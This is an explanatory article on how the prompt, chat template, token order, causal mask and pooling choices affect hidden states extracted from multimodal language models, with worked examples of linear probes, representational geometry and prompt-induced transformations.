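# How the Prompt Used for Extraction Affects the Hidden States of Multimodal Language Models

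## What is a hidden state, and why does extracting one require a prompt?

A multimodal language model is a neural network that takes in images, sound or video together with text, and produces text in reply. For each token (a small piece of the input), every layer of the network produces a vector, or long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Researchers who want to know what information a model has encoded about an input often examine these vectors instead of its written answer. They might test whether photographs of dogs and wolves produce different vectors, or whether angry and calm voices do.

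The language-model part of such a system nearly always receives the picture with text around it, made up of a short request and the fixed wording of the model's chat format. That text can change the vectors, and therefore the researcher's conclusions about the picture.

### One photograph, from pixels to answer

When LLaVA-1.5, a much-studied open model, receives a 336-by-336-pixel photograph of a dog on a beach, the photograph first goes through a vision encoder, a network that turns pictures into vectors. The encoder divides the photograph into a 24-by-24 grid of squares, each 14 by 14 pixels, and computes a vector for each square. Each vector has 1,024 numbers, the size that *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) lists for this type of encoder. An adapter, a much smaller network, then converts each vector to the length the language model uses.

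The results are 576 image tokens, the default number given on the *LLaVa* page of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and maintains a software library for running them. Each token occupies a position in the input sequence, as a word or part of a word would. *A failure of Imagination* (Singh, He and Linzen, 2026) describes the same arrangement in another open model, Qwen2.5-VL, which joins the image vectors to the text and treats them like any other token.

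The language model passes this sequence through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position, partly with information from earlier positions, while a causal mask blocks information from later ones. So the hidden state of an image token at layer 20 began as a representation of a patch of sand but now also contains some information from earlier in the input. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final input position to predict the first token of the answer.

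Qwen3-VL-8B has 36 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, according to *Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026). A single picture with an input of 300 tokens therefore yields 10,800 hidden states, or about 44 million numbers.

Differences in design also make models harder to compare. In Qwen3-VL, the adapter merges each two-by-two block of visual features into one image token. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) explains that the model also takes features from three levels of the encoder and adds them to the hidden states of the first three language-model layers. Because these layers receive new image information after the language model has begun processing, layer 2 of Qwen3-VL is not directly comparable to layer 2 of LLaVA. Audio is handled in much the same way as images. *Beyond Generative Decoding* (Wen and Tan, 2026) uses a model whose encoders turn audio and video into tokens in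 one shared sequence, and writes its hidden states as H = [h₁, h₂, …, h_T], where each h contains 3,584 numbers.

### The text around the image

LLaVA processes the image separately from the text up through the adapter, so a researcher can record vectors there without a prompt. The language model does not strictly need text either, since the interface documented in Hugging Face's *Qwen2.5-VL* page accepts ready-made vectors instead. The need for a prompt comes from training chat models on conversations in a fixed format. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* guide warns that the wrong control tokens make performance drastically worse. A hidden state taken from a badly formatted input may therefore reflect conditions that the model's training never covered.

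The format comes from a chat template, a small program that converts a list of messages into one sequence of tokens, with markers for where each turn begins and ends and who is speaking. Even models built from the same base model can have different templates. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, for example, mark the user's turn differently. Many templates also allow a system message, which usually comes first and tells the model how to behave. In Hugging Face's *Multimodal Chat Templates for Vision and Audio LLMs*, the example system message tells the model to answer in the style of a pirate, and it comes before the image.

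Suppose a researcher gives the beach photograph and the request "Describe this image." to three models, with the image first. Following the published formats, including the template file that Hugging Face provides for its small model SmolVLM, the language models receive these sequences:

| Model | Before the image | After the image | Final input position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | A start marker, the word "system", the sentence "You are a helpful assistant.", an end marker; another start marker, the word "user", a marker that opens the image | A marker that closes the image, the request, an end marker; a start marker, the word "assistant", a line break | The line break |
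| LLaVA-1.5 | The word "USER" and a colon | A line break, the request, the word "ASSISTANT" and a colon | The colon |
| SmolVLM | A start marker, the word "User" and a colon | The request, an end marker, a line break, the word "Assistant" and a colon | The colon |

The researcher typed the same three words each time. Only Qwen2.5-VL's prompt also included a sentence about being a helpful assistant, because its template adds a default system message when the user hasn't written one. SmolVLM's template and the documented LLaVA-1.5 format add no default system message.

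The end of the sequence also depends on a software setting. Templates commonly offer a "generation prompt", the few tokens that open the assistant's turn. If the researcher leaves it out, the sequence stops at the end of the user's turn, so the final input token is different and has a different function. The *Chat templates* guide notes that the model may then continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

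### Choices behind an extraction

Before extracting hidden states, a researcher therefore has to choose the text, the template, and the order of image and text. SmolVLM's template prints the parts of a message in the order the researcher lists them, and one example on the Qwen2.5-VL page puts the question before two images and a video.

Next, the researcher chooses the hook point, the place in the network where they record the vectors. It may be the output of the encoder, the adapter or any layer of the language model. They then decide which positions' vectors to keep and whether to combine them.

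Mean pooling averages the hidden states into one vector: v = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n. For example, the states (2, 0) and (0, 4) become (1, 2). Xu, Tiwari and Zhang (2026), in *From Perception to Integration*, average over only the image tokens, separately at each layer. Averaging over the whole sequence is easier to program but includes the text tokens. If there are 24 text tokens, they make up 4 percent of the positions when there are 576 image tokens and 27 percent when there are 64.

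The alternative is to keep only the vector from the final input position. Wen and Tan choose it because that token can draw on everything before it, which makes its vector a natural summary of the whole input. When software processes inputs of unequal length together, it fills out the shorter ones with blank tokens. If the blanks go on the right, a shorter input's last vector belongs to a blank, so Wen and Tan explicitly locate the last real token.

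Published studies combine these options in different ways. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) reports separate tests for the vision encoder, the image part of the language model and the text part. In *Benchmarking and Mechanistic Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Cross-Depiction Assembly Instruction Alignment*, Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026) compare the last layer's vector at the final input position with averages over the diagram, video and text tokens. All of these count as "the model's hidden states", but a finding about one set may not hold for another.

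### Linear probes and representational geometry

Once the vectors are in hand, two kinds of analysis dominate. A linear probe is a simple classifier that the researcher trains on hidden states while leaving the model itself unchanged. For a yes-or-no attribute it computes

score = w · h + b

where h is the hidden state, and the weights w and the offset b come from labelled examples. A positive score means yes. If hidden states had only two numbers, and training gave w = (1, −2) and b = 0, then the state (3, 1) would score 3 − 2 = 1 and count as "dog", while (1, 2) would score 1 − 4 = −3 and count as "not dog". The result that matters is accuracy on images that played no part in the training, compared with chance.

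Representational geometry needs no labels. It is the pattern of distances or similarities among the hidden states of a set of inputs, and a common measure of distance is

d(i, j) = 1 − cos(hᵢ, hⱼ)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Let a dog have the state (1, 0), a wolf (0.8, 0.6) and a teapot (0, 1). The dog is then 0.2 from the wolf and 1 from the teapot. Now suppose that some prompt added (3, 3) to every state. The distance from dog to teapot would collapse from 1 to 0.04, although the prompt had treated all three pictures identically.

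Some measures remove such a common shift. One is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Liu and colleagues use to compare two whole sets of vectors. They subtract the average from each set and compute

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where each row of X and Y is one item's vector and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A value of 1 means that the two sets have the same arrangement, apart from rotation and overall scale, and 0 means that the arrangements are unrelated. For 113 furniture-assembly steps, Liu and colleagues found values near 0 between the vectors for printed diagrams and those for video of the same steps. This concerns arrangement only. Either set could still hold plenty of information about the furniture.

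### Present, readable and used

A successful probe invites the conclusion that the model "knows" the attribute, and that word runs together three separate questions.

Information is present in a hidden state if some method, however complex, could recover it. For probing, it is readable if a simple classifier can recover it. Information can be present without being readable. Suppose the attribute is whether two numbers have the same sign. The states (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are "yes", and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are "no". No straight line separates the two groups, so a linear probe fails, but a classifier that multiplies the numbers succeeds. Researchers can check for this by running a more flexible classifier alongside the linear one. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, the flexible classifier gained at most 0.02 in accuracy on features from one vision encoder, so the linear probe missed little in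 that case. A probe can also succeed by using superficial regularities in the data. Singh and colleagues guard against this by retraining their probes on a language model with random weights, where anything the probes still find can't come from what the model learned.

Information is used if it affects the answer, and there is strong evidence that models hold information they don't use. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested Qwen models on pictures in which the true count of something differs from the familiar one, such as a five-legged dog. When a model wrongly gave the familiar number, a probe at some intermediate layer put more than half its probability on the true count in 49.8 percent of cases for the 3B model and 62.5 percent for the 7B model. The probes were small neural networks rather than linear probes, so these figures are better evidence that the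 true count was present than that it was easy to read. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) found a similar gap using a linear probe, which could read the ground positions of objects from the hidden states of Qwen3-VL models about as well as from exact pixel measurements. Yet when the same models drew the scene from above, their maps kept only 0.25 and 0.31 of the true ratio of depth to width.

Testing whether a model uses the information in its hidden states requires an intervention. Xu and colleagues take two matched images that differ only in the feature that decides the answer. At a chosen layer, they replace the first image's token states with the second's, let the model finish, and check whether its scores move towards the second image's answer. As a control, they repeat the swap with an image that has the same answer as the first. In early and middle layers, the matched swap moved scores in the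 expected direction more often than the control did. At the last layer tested, this advantage was less consistent, even though a probe could still recover some attributes from late layers. Perhaps the relevant information had already passed from the image tokens to later tokens by then, but the swap alone can't confirm this.

Terms vary between authors. For example, *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding* (Billa, 2026) calls information "present" if a probe can recover it and "accessible" if the language model itself can extract it.

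### The image and the text together

All three questions are about the image, but a hidden state inside the language model generally depends on both the image and the text, h = f(image, text). The text can contribute information of its own. Xu and colleagues trained control probes on the question tokens with no image present. These probes stayed near chance on three of the four tasks. They did better on the fourth, naming a partly hidden shape, because the list of candidate answers in the question already revealed something about the correct one.

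Text also affects what a given position holds. *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes probes at the final input position, after a multiple-choice question about which of two objects is closer. On rendered scenes, probes for the closer object itself were generally near chance. Probes for the correct option letters, which appear only in the prompt, reached 91.3 percent in a Qwen model and 85.3 percent in OneVision. A researcher who probed that position for depth alone could easily have concluded that the model no longer represented it.

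A question like that is a task prompt, an instruction that asks for a specific attribute. Researchers who want a general account of the image usually write a neutral prompt instead, a short generic instruction such as "Describe this image." that is meant to favour no attribute over another. But "Describe" is still an instruction, and the template still adds its own words. The researcher wants to measure how the model encodes the photograph, but the recorded vectors encode the photograph together with some text.

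## Which hidden states can the prompt reach?

In most current models, text can change the hidden states of image tokens only if it comes before the image. This is true at every layer. The hidden state at the final input position can depend on the whole input. So a researcher who puts "Describe this image." after the photograph and records only the image tokens' hidden states will get the same vectors whatever the request says.

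### Following the causal mask through the layers

Positions exchange information through attention. Each layer computes a score for every pair of positions and converts the scores into weights, which determine how much one position takes from another. Pei, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Causal Mask Attention for Vision-Language Inference*, write the step as

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M) V

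where QKᵀ contains the scores, √d scales them, and V contains the information that positions pass on. M is the causal mask. Its entry for position i drawing on position j is 0 if j ≤ i and minus infinity if j comes later. Softmax takes the exponential of each entry, so minus infinity becomes a weight of exactly 0.

Suppose an input has a system message at positions 1 to 10, 576 image tokens at positions 11 to 586, and a request with the template's closing tokens at positions 587 to 600. In the first layer, the last image token gives zero attention weight to positions 587 to 600, so its new state depends only on positions 1 to 586. In the second layer, its state depends on the first-layer states of those same positions, which also contain nothing from the request. The same is true at every later layer, because the other operations in a layer work on each position separately.

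The hidden states of the system message contain no information about the picture, so they are the same whichever picture is used. Each token of the request can use information from the whole picture and the words before it. Position 600, the final input position, can use information from the system message, the picture and the complete request.

The mask also applies between image tokens. In the language model, the first image token cannot attend to later ones, although the vision encoder has usually already mixed information from all the patches into it.

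Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision normally receive the system message first, then the images, then the question, according to *RI-Prune* (2026), a paper on discarding redundant image tokens. Text between images can affect the hidden states of later images but not earlier ones. Likewise, when text and audio share a causal sequence, text can affect only the audio tokens that come after it.

### Testing for an exact zero

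The derivation predicts a difference of exactly zero. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, using Qwen3-VL-8B and SmolVLM2-2.2B. They paired photographs with requests whose safety can depend on the photograph, such as how to serve a dish that may be fresh or spoiled. They replaced each request with a fixed placeholder or with the request from another pair, and compared the image-token states at four layers of each model.

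With the image first, the largest change was 0.0 at every layer tested in both models, but it reached 155.7 when the request came first. The reversed order serves as a control, because an extraction script that accidentally saved the same vectors each time would produce zeros in both orders.

An earlier run did not give zero for Qwen3-VL. Removing the request seemed to change its image tokens by 0.0175 at the first layer tested and by 4.98 at the last. SmolVLM2's image tokens did not change, which suggested that text could reach the image tokens in one model but not in the other. Zhang and colleagues checked this by adding filler text that contained no request. At the deepest layer, the filler moved the image tokens by 2.60, while removing the request moved them by 2.06.

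The cause was rounding. The models ran in bf16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. A longer input changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes how it rounds them. Once all versions of an input had the same number of tokens, the difference in Qwen3-VL disappeared. A researcher who compares prompts of unequal length may well see small changes in image tokens that are unrelated to the prompts' content.

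At the final input position, by contrast, the hidden state depended strongly on the request. Zhang and colleagues took photographs paired with both a harmless and a harmful request and measured the relative distance between the two states. This distance rose from 0.055 at layer 4 to 0.75 at layer 35 in Qwen3-VL, and from 0.14 to 0.42 in SmolVLM2. Changing the request also flipped many predictions of a probe trained at that position with the original requests.

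### When text comes before the image

The figure of 155.7 is the largest single change, so it gives little idea of a typical one. Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) provide a better sense of scale in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*. They ran Qwen3-VL-8B on pictures from NaturalBench, a set of deliberately difficult visual questions, and took the image tokens' hidden states at layer 18. They used the cosine, where 1 means the same direction, to compare these with the states each picture produced with no text in front of it.

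| Order of the input | Average cosine to the image alone |
|---|---|
| Image, system message, question | 1.000 |
| System message, image, question | 0.91 |
| System message, question, image | 0.86 |

In the middle row, the question comes after the image and cannot affect its hidden states, so the system message causes the whole drop in cosine from 1.000 to 0.91, an angle of about 24 degrees. The system message is a stock description of a chat between a curious user and a helpful assistant, and is not about any specific image. Moving the question in front of the image as well widened the average angle to about 31 degrees. For the most affected patches, the cosine fell to 0.62, or about 52 degrees.

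So on average, the system message accounted for most of the shift. This matters for neutral prompts because some templates, such as Qwen2.5-VL's, put a default system message before the image.

These cosines are hard to judge without a comparison. Zhang and colleagues found one when a programming error saved the averaged image-token vectors of one picture under the names of others. The mismatched vectors came from different photographs and even different layers, yet their cosines stayed above 0.99. If unrelated pictures can be that similar, a cosine of 0.91 may be a substantial change. However, the two studies measured different things, since Abhinandan and colleagues compared individual patches rather than averages. Researchers need to compare the prompt's effect with the differences between images, in the same model and at the same layer.

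Abhinandan and colleagues also asked two questions about a picture of a living room with football on the television and a sleeping cat, one about the sport and the other about the cat. When the image came first, the hidden states of the image tokens were the same for both questions at every layer. When the question came first, the cosine similarity between the two versions fell to 0.825 at the final layer.

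Measured from the image alone, the changes that the two questions made to the image tokens were 92 to 96 percent the same. The remaining difference was spread over the whole picture rather than concentrated on the television or the cat. The test used a single image, and the team treats the result as only suggestive.

In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) also found evidence for the basic effect. When they put a question before the image in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, they could tell from an object's image tokens whether the question was about that object.

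### Changed image states and worse answers

Abhinandan and colleagues found that several models answered worse when the question came before the image, even though this order lets the image tokens reflect the question. Each NaturalBench group has two pictures with two questions each, and a model gets credit only if all four answers are right. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.351 with the question after the image and 0.270 with the question before it. Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and LLaVA-1.5 also did worse with the question first, by 8 to 18 percentage points. The order made no significant difference for Gemma-3-27B.

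The problem seems to arise at the final input position, where the answer begins. When the question comes first, hundreds or thousands of image tokens separate it from that position. To test whether this matters, Abhinandan and colleagues blocked attention from the final position to either the question or the image on 250 yes-or-no items. With the question last, blocking the question lowered accuracy by 5.6 points and blocking the image had no effect. With the question first, blocking the image lowered accuracy by 9.6 points and blocking the question had no effect. Blocking removes only the direct connection, and information can still reach the final position through the tokens in between, so these results don't measure everything the model takes from the question or the image.

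A further experiment by Abhinandan and colleagues separates the two effects more cleanly by stating the question both before and after the image. The causal mask kept the image tokens the same as with the question first, yet the score rose from 0.270 to 0.350. The changed image tokens therefore had not caused the low score. They didn't help on this benchmark either, since the score with the question only at the end was 0.351. On Winoground, which tests whether models can match similar captions to similar pictures, stating the question twice did help, raising the score from 0.318 to 0.375.

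Accuracy is a poor guide to whether a prompt has changed the representation of the image, because two prompts can produce the same image tokens but very different answers.

### What averaging does to the prompt's share

Averaging over the whole sequence mixes positions that the prompt can reach with positions that it can't. Suppose there are 576 image tokens and 45 text tokens, counting the request and the template. The pooled vector is

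v = (576/621) · (average image token) + (45/621) · (average text token)

The text positions have 45/621, or about 7 percent, of the weight in the pooled vector. With the image first, changing the request does not change the image average. So if the change moves the average text vector by 10 units, the pooled vector moves by about 0.7.

Text makes up a smaller share of the tokens when the pictures are larger. The prompts that Abhinandan and colleagues gave to Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 2,305 image tokens and 65 text tokens, so text would make up less than 3 percent.

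The prompt's 7 percent weight in the average does not measure its influence on the result, partly because the vectors differ in length. *LatentLens* (2026), a study of what image tokens represent inside language models, found that image vectors were longer than text vectors in every model it examined, often by a factor of 10 to 100. *The Unseen Bias* (2025) measured vectors on both sides of the adapter and found that a substantial gap remained after it in all the models it analysed. If each image vector is ten times as long as each text vector, the text contributes 45 parts out of 5,805, or less than 1 percent, of the total length that goes into the average.

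The text can still matter, because a probe or a distance measure depends on how the vectors differ between inputs. Suppose that for two photographs the average image tokens are (50, 1) and (50, 2), while the average text tokens are (1, 10) and (1, −10). The image vectors are about five times as long, but nearly all of that length comes from the first component, which is the same for both photographs. After weighting, the image part contributes a difference of 0.93 between the two pooled vectors, and the text part contributes 1.45, even though the text has only 7 percent of the weight.

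There is some evidence that this happens in practice. In *Generative Giants, Retrieval Weaklings*, Feng, Sheng and colleagues (2025) used averaged hidden states for retrieval, the task of finding the stored item that best matches a query. Performance hardly changed when they left the image tokens out of the average, but it fell sharply when they left out the prompt tokens.

However, the experiment can't show that the picture was unimportant. Its queries combined a picture with text, so the text tokens contained part of the query. Text after the picture could also have taken in visual information, which is why the hidden states at those positions differ between photographs even when the prompt stays the same. Tokens before the picture add the same amount to every average, so they shift all the averages equally.

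### Averaging or the final position

The prompt can have its full effect on the hidden state at the final input position. Studies disagree about whether that state or an average across positions is the better summary, and much of the disagreement seems to be due to differences in training.

Feng and colleagues used models not trained for retrieval and found that averaging over all positions worked consistently better than taking the last one. *M3DR* (2025), which trained a version of Gemma 3 to retrieve documents, found the reverse. Its last-token version scored 49.31 on a standard measure of ranking quality, and its averaging version scored 35.85. Such training teaches a model to summarize the input at its last position. In an ordinary chat model, the last position mainly predicts the first word of the reply, so its contents depend heavily on what the prompt asks for.

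A text-only study is consistent with this. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that averaging and taking the largest value in each dimension gave similar results, while using the last token could be unstable and varied between models.

If the attribute depends only on the picture, even a probe can do worse at the final position than on averaged image tokens. Zhang and colleagues compared the two on VSCBench, a set of safety questions in which the image determines the right label. They measured the chance that a probe ranks a hazardous example above a harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing. For SmolVLM2 this was 0.87 with averaged image tokens and 0.72 at the final position. For Qwen3-VL it was 0.93 and 0.85. When the correct label also depends on the request, averaged image tokens cannot be enough on their own, because they contain nothing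 about the request when the image comes first.

### Models with other masks or other routes

All of this assumes a causal mask over the whole sequence, but some models use a different mask. PaliGemma, a small open model from Google, divides its input into a prefix, which contains the image and the task, and a suffix, which contains the answer. Every position in the prefix can attend to every other, so image tokens can "lookahead" at the task even though it comes after them (*PaliGemma*, 2024).

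Whether the prompt can reach PaliGemma's image tokens also depends on how a researcher uses the model. *VLM4VLA* (2026), a comparison of models for controlling robots, puts only the image in PaliGemma's prefix and the robot's instruction in the suffix, so the instruction cannot reach the image tokens. Two groups could therefore both report using "PaliGemma's image tokens, with the text after the image" even though the text could reach those tokens in only one group's setup.

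Other models relax the causal mask only between image tokens. Abhinandan and colleagues established from Gemma 3's code that image tokens from the same picture can attend to each other in both directions. *From Drop-off to Recovery* (2026), a study of how models locate the outlines of objects, trained models with a similar rule. Under that rule, position q can attend to position k if both are image tokens or if k does not come after q. In both cases, image tokens still cannot attend to later text.

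The mask can also be changed in software after training. Pei and colleagues altered it in LLaVA so that image tokens could attend to later text but not to later image tokens. On TextVQA, a benchmark of questions about writing in photographs, its score rose from 32.0 to 38.5.

| Model and input | Can text after the image change the image vectors? |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, SmolVLM2 | No |
| Gemma 3 | No |
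| PaliGemma, request in the prefix | Yes |
| PaliGemma, request in the suffix | No |
| LLaVA with the mask altered to admit later text | Yes |
| InstructBLIP, instruction also given to its image-compression stage | Yes |

Some designs feed visual information into the language model layer by layer instead of placing the image in the sequence. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) found that image vectors in such models stay separate from the text vectors at every depth, because the language model does not gradually transform them. An "image token at layer 20" in one of these models has no close equivalent in LLaVA or Qwen.

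In InstructBLIP, an influential model from 2023, the instruction affects the image vectors before they reach the language model. A network called the Q-Former sits between the vision encoder and the language model and compresses the picture into a short list of vectors, typically 32. The Q-Former also receives the instruction, which helps determine what those vectors contain. Reordering the language model's input therefore cannot remove the instruction's effect on them.

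*Understanding Multimodal Hallucination with Parameter-Free Representation Alignment* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) made an early comparison of this route with the ordinary one. Its measure, Pfram, requires no probe. It takes one picture and ranks the others by how similar their hidden states are to that picture's. It then ranks them by how many objects they share with it, according to human labels, and scores the agreement between the two rankings from 0 to 1. The team used random samples of 1,600 photographs, each with at least five kinds of object. Across ten models, the score for the vectors entering the language model correlated at 0.77 with accuracy on questions about which objects were present.

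For that comparison, Wang and colleagues gave the models only images. They then added instructions to two models. In InstructBLIP the text entered the Q-Former, and in LLaVA it came before the image. One instruction asked the model to identify the objects. The other was much the same curious-user text that Abhinandan and colleagues later used as their system message. Some runs used the same instruction for every image, and others varied it randomly between images.

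When the instructions varied, the Pfram score dropped markedly in InstructBLIP and less in LLaVA. When every picture had the same instruction, the score rose slightly in InstructBLIP but did not consistently rise in LLaVA. Wang and colleagues concluded that instructions have a stronger effect through a Q-Former than through a language model. This conclusion calls for some caution because they also say that Pfram values can be ranked but not subtracted, which makes it hard to compare the sizes of drops in different models.

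The direction of the change is easier to trust. In both models, varying the instruction made pictures with the same objects harder to match, because some of the differences between the pictures' vectors came from the text.

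## How does an instruction rearrange the states it reaches?

A new instruction mainly shifts the hidden states of all inputs by the same amount and in the same direction. It also makes smaller changes that differ between inputs and rearrange their states according to the attribute the instruction asks about. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (Cheng and Kriegeskorte, 2026) measured both effects at the final input position. Either effect can change a researcher's result, depending on the measurement. A common shift can make a probe trained under another prompt inaccurate, but it does not change the distance between the hidden states of any two pictures.

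### The same inputs under two prompts

Cheng and Kriegeskorte tested three models on texts (OPT-2.7B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B) and three on pictures (BLIP-2, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B). They used three text datasets and three picture datasets, each with two attributes to ask about. For example, 1,920 short stories combined eight emotions with eight topics, and 1,920 pictures showed four kinds of scene as plain photographs or in one of six artistic styles. The other text datasets contained 1,440 passages in different writing styles and 1,247 texts with numbers. The other picture datasets contained 1,600 pictures that evoke different emotions and 1,000 everyday photographs with varying numbers of people.

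Some prompts were open questions, such as "What emotion does this text express?" Others were specific, such as "Does this text express joy?", or irrelevant, such as "What is the capital of France?" The team gave each model the same inputs under a source prompt A and a target prompt B, and recorded the state at the final input position in every layer. They measured the overall change as

change = ‖Xᴮ − Xᴬ‖² / ‖Xᴬ‖²

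where each row of Xᴬ is one input's state under prompt A, and the same row of Xᴮ is that input's state under prompt B.

The change was between 0.0001 and 0.01 in early layers and grew almost steadily to between 0.1 and 1 near the top. Because the formula squares lengths, the difference between the two states grew from about 1–10 percent of a state's length to about 32–100 percent. A researcher who compares prompts only at an early layer may therefore see little effect. Replacing an irrelevant question with a relevant one changed the states most, and switching between two specific questions about the same attribute, such as one about joy and one about sadness, changed them least.

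To find out whether the inputs had also moved relative to one another, Cheng and Kriegeskorte computed the distance between the hidden states of every pair of inputs and compared the pattern with an ideal one. If the attribute is the number of people, the ideal distance between two photographs is the difference between their counts, so a photograph of two people should be close to one of three and far from one of ten. Agreement with the ideal pattern rose with depth, and in the top layers it was clearly higher when the prompt asked about the attribute. In layer 27 of LLaVA-OneVision, the states for 1,000 photographs were arranged roughly by count when the prompt was "How many people are in this image?" but not when it was "Are there people in this image?"

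### Five kinds of map

Cheng and Kriegeskorte then asked how complicated the change from prompt A to prompt B is. They looked for a map that takes an input's state under A and predicts its state under B, using the same map for every input. They fitted five types of map, each of which includes the types above it as special cases:

| Map | Formula | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | b + (x − a) | Shift all states equally |
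| Rotation with uniform scaling | b + c(x − a)Q | Also turn or reflect the whole set, and enlarge or shrink it evenly |
| Rotation with axis scaling | b + (x − a)QD | Also stretch each axis by a different amount |
| Affine | b + (x − a)M | Also mix the axes in any linear way |
| Nonlinear | b + g(x − a) | Also bend the set |

Here x is a state under prompt A, and a and b are the average states under A and B. Q is a rotation or reflection, c is a positive number, D contains one scaling factor per axis, M is any matrix, and g is a small neural network.

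The team fitted each map on four-fifths of the inputs and tested it on the rest, repeating this until every input had been in the test set. They let RSS₀ be the squared error when the prediction is just the unchanged state under A, and RSSₖ the error after applying map k. The share of the change that the map explains is

R²ₖ = (RSS₀ − RSSₖ) / RSS₀

and each map gets credit only for what it adds to the one before. If the error were 100 with no map, 40 after translation and 35 after rotation with uniform scaling, translation would get 0.60 and rotation 0.05.

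Translation explained the largest share of the change. Affine mixing added the next largest share, then rotation with uniform scaling, and axis scaling and nonlinearity added the least. The order was the same in all six groups of prompt pairs. Translation dominated in the early layers, and the other maps contributed more in the middle and later ones. In early layers, translation explained somewhat less of the change in OPT-2.7B than in the other two language models, and in late layers it explained somewhat more in BLIP-2 than in the other two vision-language models.

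The maps carried over only partly to new kinds of input. When the team fitted maps for LLaVA-OneVision on one picture dataset and applied them to another, translation explained less of the change, and more of it required the complex maps or remained unexplained. A shift estimated on one dataset may therefore be a poor correction for another.

The share of change that a map explains is also a poor guide to its effect on representational geometry. Translation explains the largest share, but it adds the same vector t to every state, and (x + t) − (y + t) = x − y, so all distances between inputs stay the same. Rotation also preserves distances, and uniform scaling multiplies them all by the same number. The rearrangement of photographs by count must therefore come from the part of the change that these maps don't explain.

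### Putting the mapped states back into the model

A map that predicts states well might still miss whatever affects the model's answer. To test this, Cheng and Kriegeskorte ran the models on new inputs under prompt A and replaced the state at the final input position, in one layer at a time, with its mapped version. The model then continued from that layer and wrote an answer. As a reference, they also inserted the input's real state under prompt B. This reference still differs from running the model with prompt B, because the rest of the context comes from prompt A.

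Axis scaling partly recovered the geometry of the target task, and affine maps nearly recovered it. Nonlinear maps came closest, but they improved on affine maps by less than affine maps improved on axis scaling.

The map's only input for a new photograph is that photograph's state under prompt A. If the mapped states are arranged by the number of people, the states under prompt A must already contain information about that number, regardless of the question in prompt A. Prompt B makes this information more prominent in the geometry of the states.

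The effect on answers was different. Translation alone changed the models' behaviour substantially, and each more flexible map brought it closer to the behaviour under prompt B. Some of the printed examples suggest that translation changed the type of answer and that rotation with uniform scaling made the answer depend on the picture. When LLaVA-OneVision received a photograph and the question "What is 2+2?", it answered "4". After a translation towards "How many people are in this image?", it answered "two" for six of seven photographs. For three of those six, the real prompt-B state led to answers of zero, zero and "five". Rotation with uniform scaling gave the same three counts. These are only seven examples, and the later layers could still get information from the image tokens, so the answers are weaker evidence than the geometry about what the replaced state contained.

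A rotation changes no distances between states, so a distance measure cannot detect it. It can still matter a great deal, probably because the later layers have fixed weights that respond to particular directions. If the rotation moves the information about the count to a different direction, those layers may not detect it.

A change of prompt can lose linearly readable information even when an affine map describes the change well. An affine map preserves all of this information only if it is invertible, meaning that another map could undo it. Each state in Qwen3-VL-8B contains 4,096 numbers, but for the everyday photographs the team estimated M from only 800 pictures at a time. The states of 800 pictures can differ from one another in at most 799 directions, so the fitted matrix cannot be invertible over all 4,096. It describes the change in these photographs' states well, but the new prompt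 might lose information in other directions without affecting the fit.

### What each change does to a measurement

A small example shows how these maps affect probes and distances. Suppose that each hidden state has two numbers, and that four photographs have these states under prompt A:

- dog on a beach (1, 2)
- dog in snow (1, −2)
- wolf on a beach (−1, 2)
- wolf in snow (−1, −2)

The first number depends on the species and the second on the scene. A probe that uses the first number as its score and labels positive scores "dog" classifies all four correctly. The beach dog's nearest neighbour is the beach wolf, at distance 2, while the snow dog is at distance 4.

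Suppose that prompt B adds (3, 0) to every state. The dogs now score 4 and the wolves 2, so the fixed probe, trained under prompt A, classifies all four animals as dogs. Its accuracy falls to 50 percent, although it still scores every dog above every wolf. A probe retrained under prompt B only has to subtract 3 from the score to classify all four correctly. All distances and nearest neighbours stay the same.

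A quarter-turn changes each state (x, y) to (−y, x). The fixed probe's scores are now −2 for both beach pictures and 2 for both snow pictures, so it sorts the animals by scene. Even its ranking no longer separates the species. The retrained probe uses the second number instead and makes no mistakes.

Now suppose that prompt B asks about the species and multiplies the first number by 3. Both probes remain perfect, but the beach dog is now 6 from the beach wolf and still 4 from the snow dog, so its nearest neighbour changes from the animal in the same scene to the animal of the same species. A researcher who looked only at neighbours might conclude that the model recognizes species only under prompt B, even though the species probe is perfect under both prompts.

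Mixing the axes can also break a fixed probe. If prompt B subtracts the second number from the first, the beach dog moves to (−1, 2) and the snow wolf to (1, −2), and the fixed probe misclassifies both. A retrained probe that adds the two numbers recovers the species of all four.

The retrained probe succeeds each time for a general reason. Suppose that a prompt changes each state h, now written as a column, to Mh + t, where M is invertible. The new weights and offset

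w′ = (Mᵀ)⁻¹w and b′ = b − w′ · t

give exactly the old scores, since w′ · (Mh + t) + b′ = w · h + b. Xu and Liu (2023), in *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks*, use this property to argue that distances and cosines are unreliable guides to how well a linear probe can do, because an invertible linear map can change them without changing the best probe's error. The property holds strictly only for probes with no penalty on large weights.

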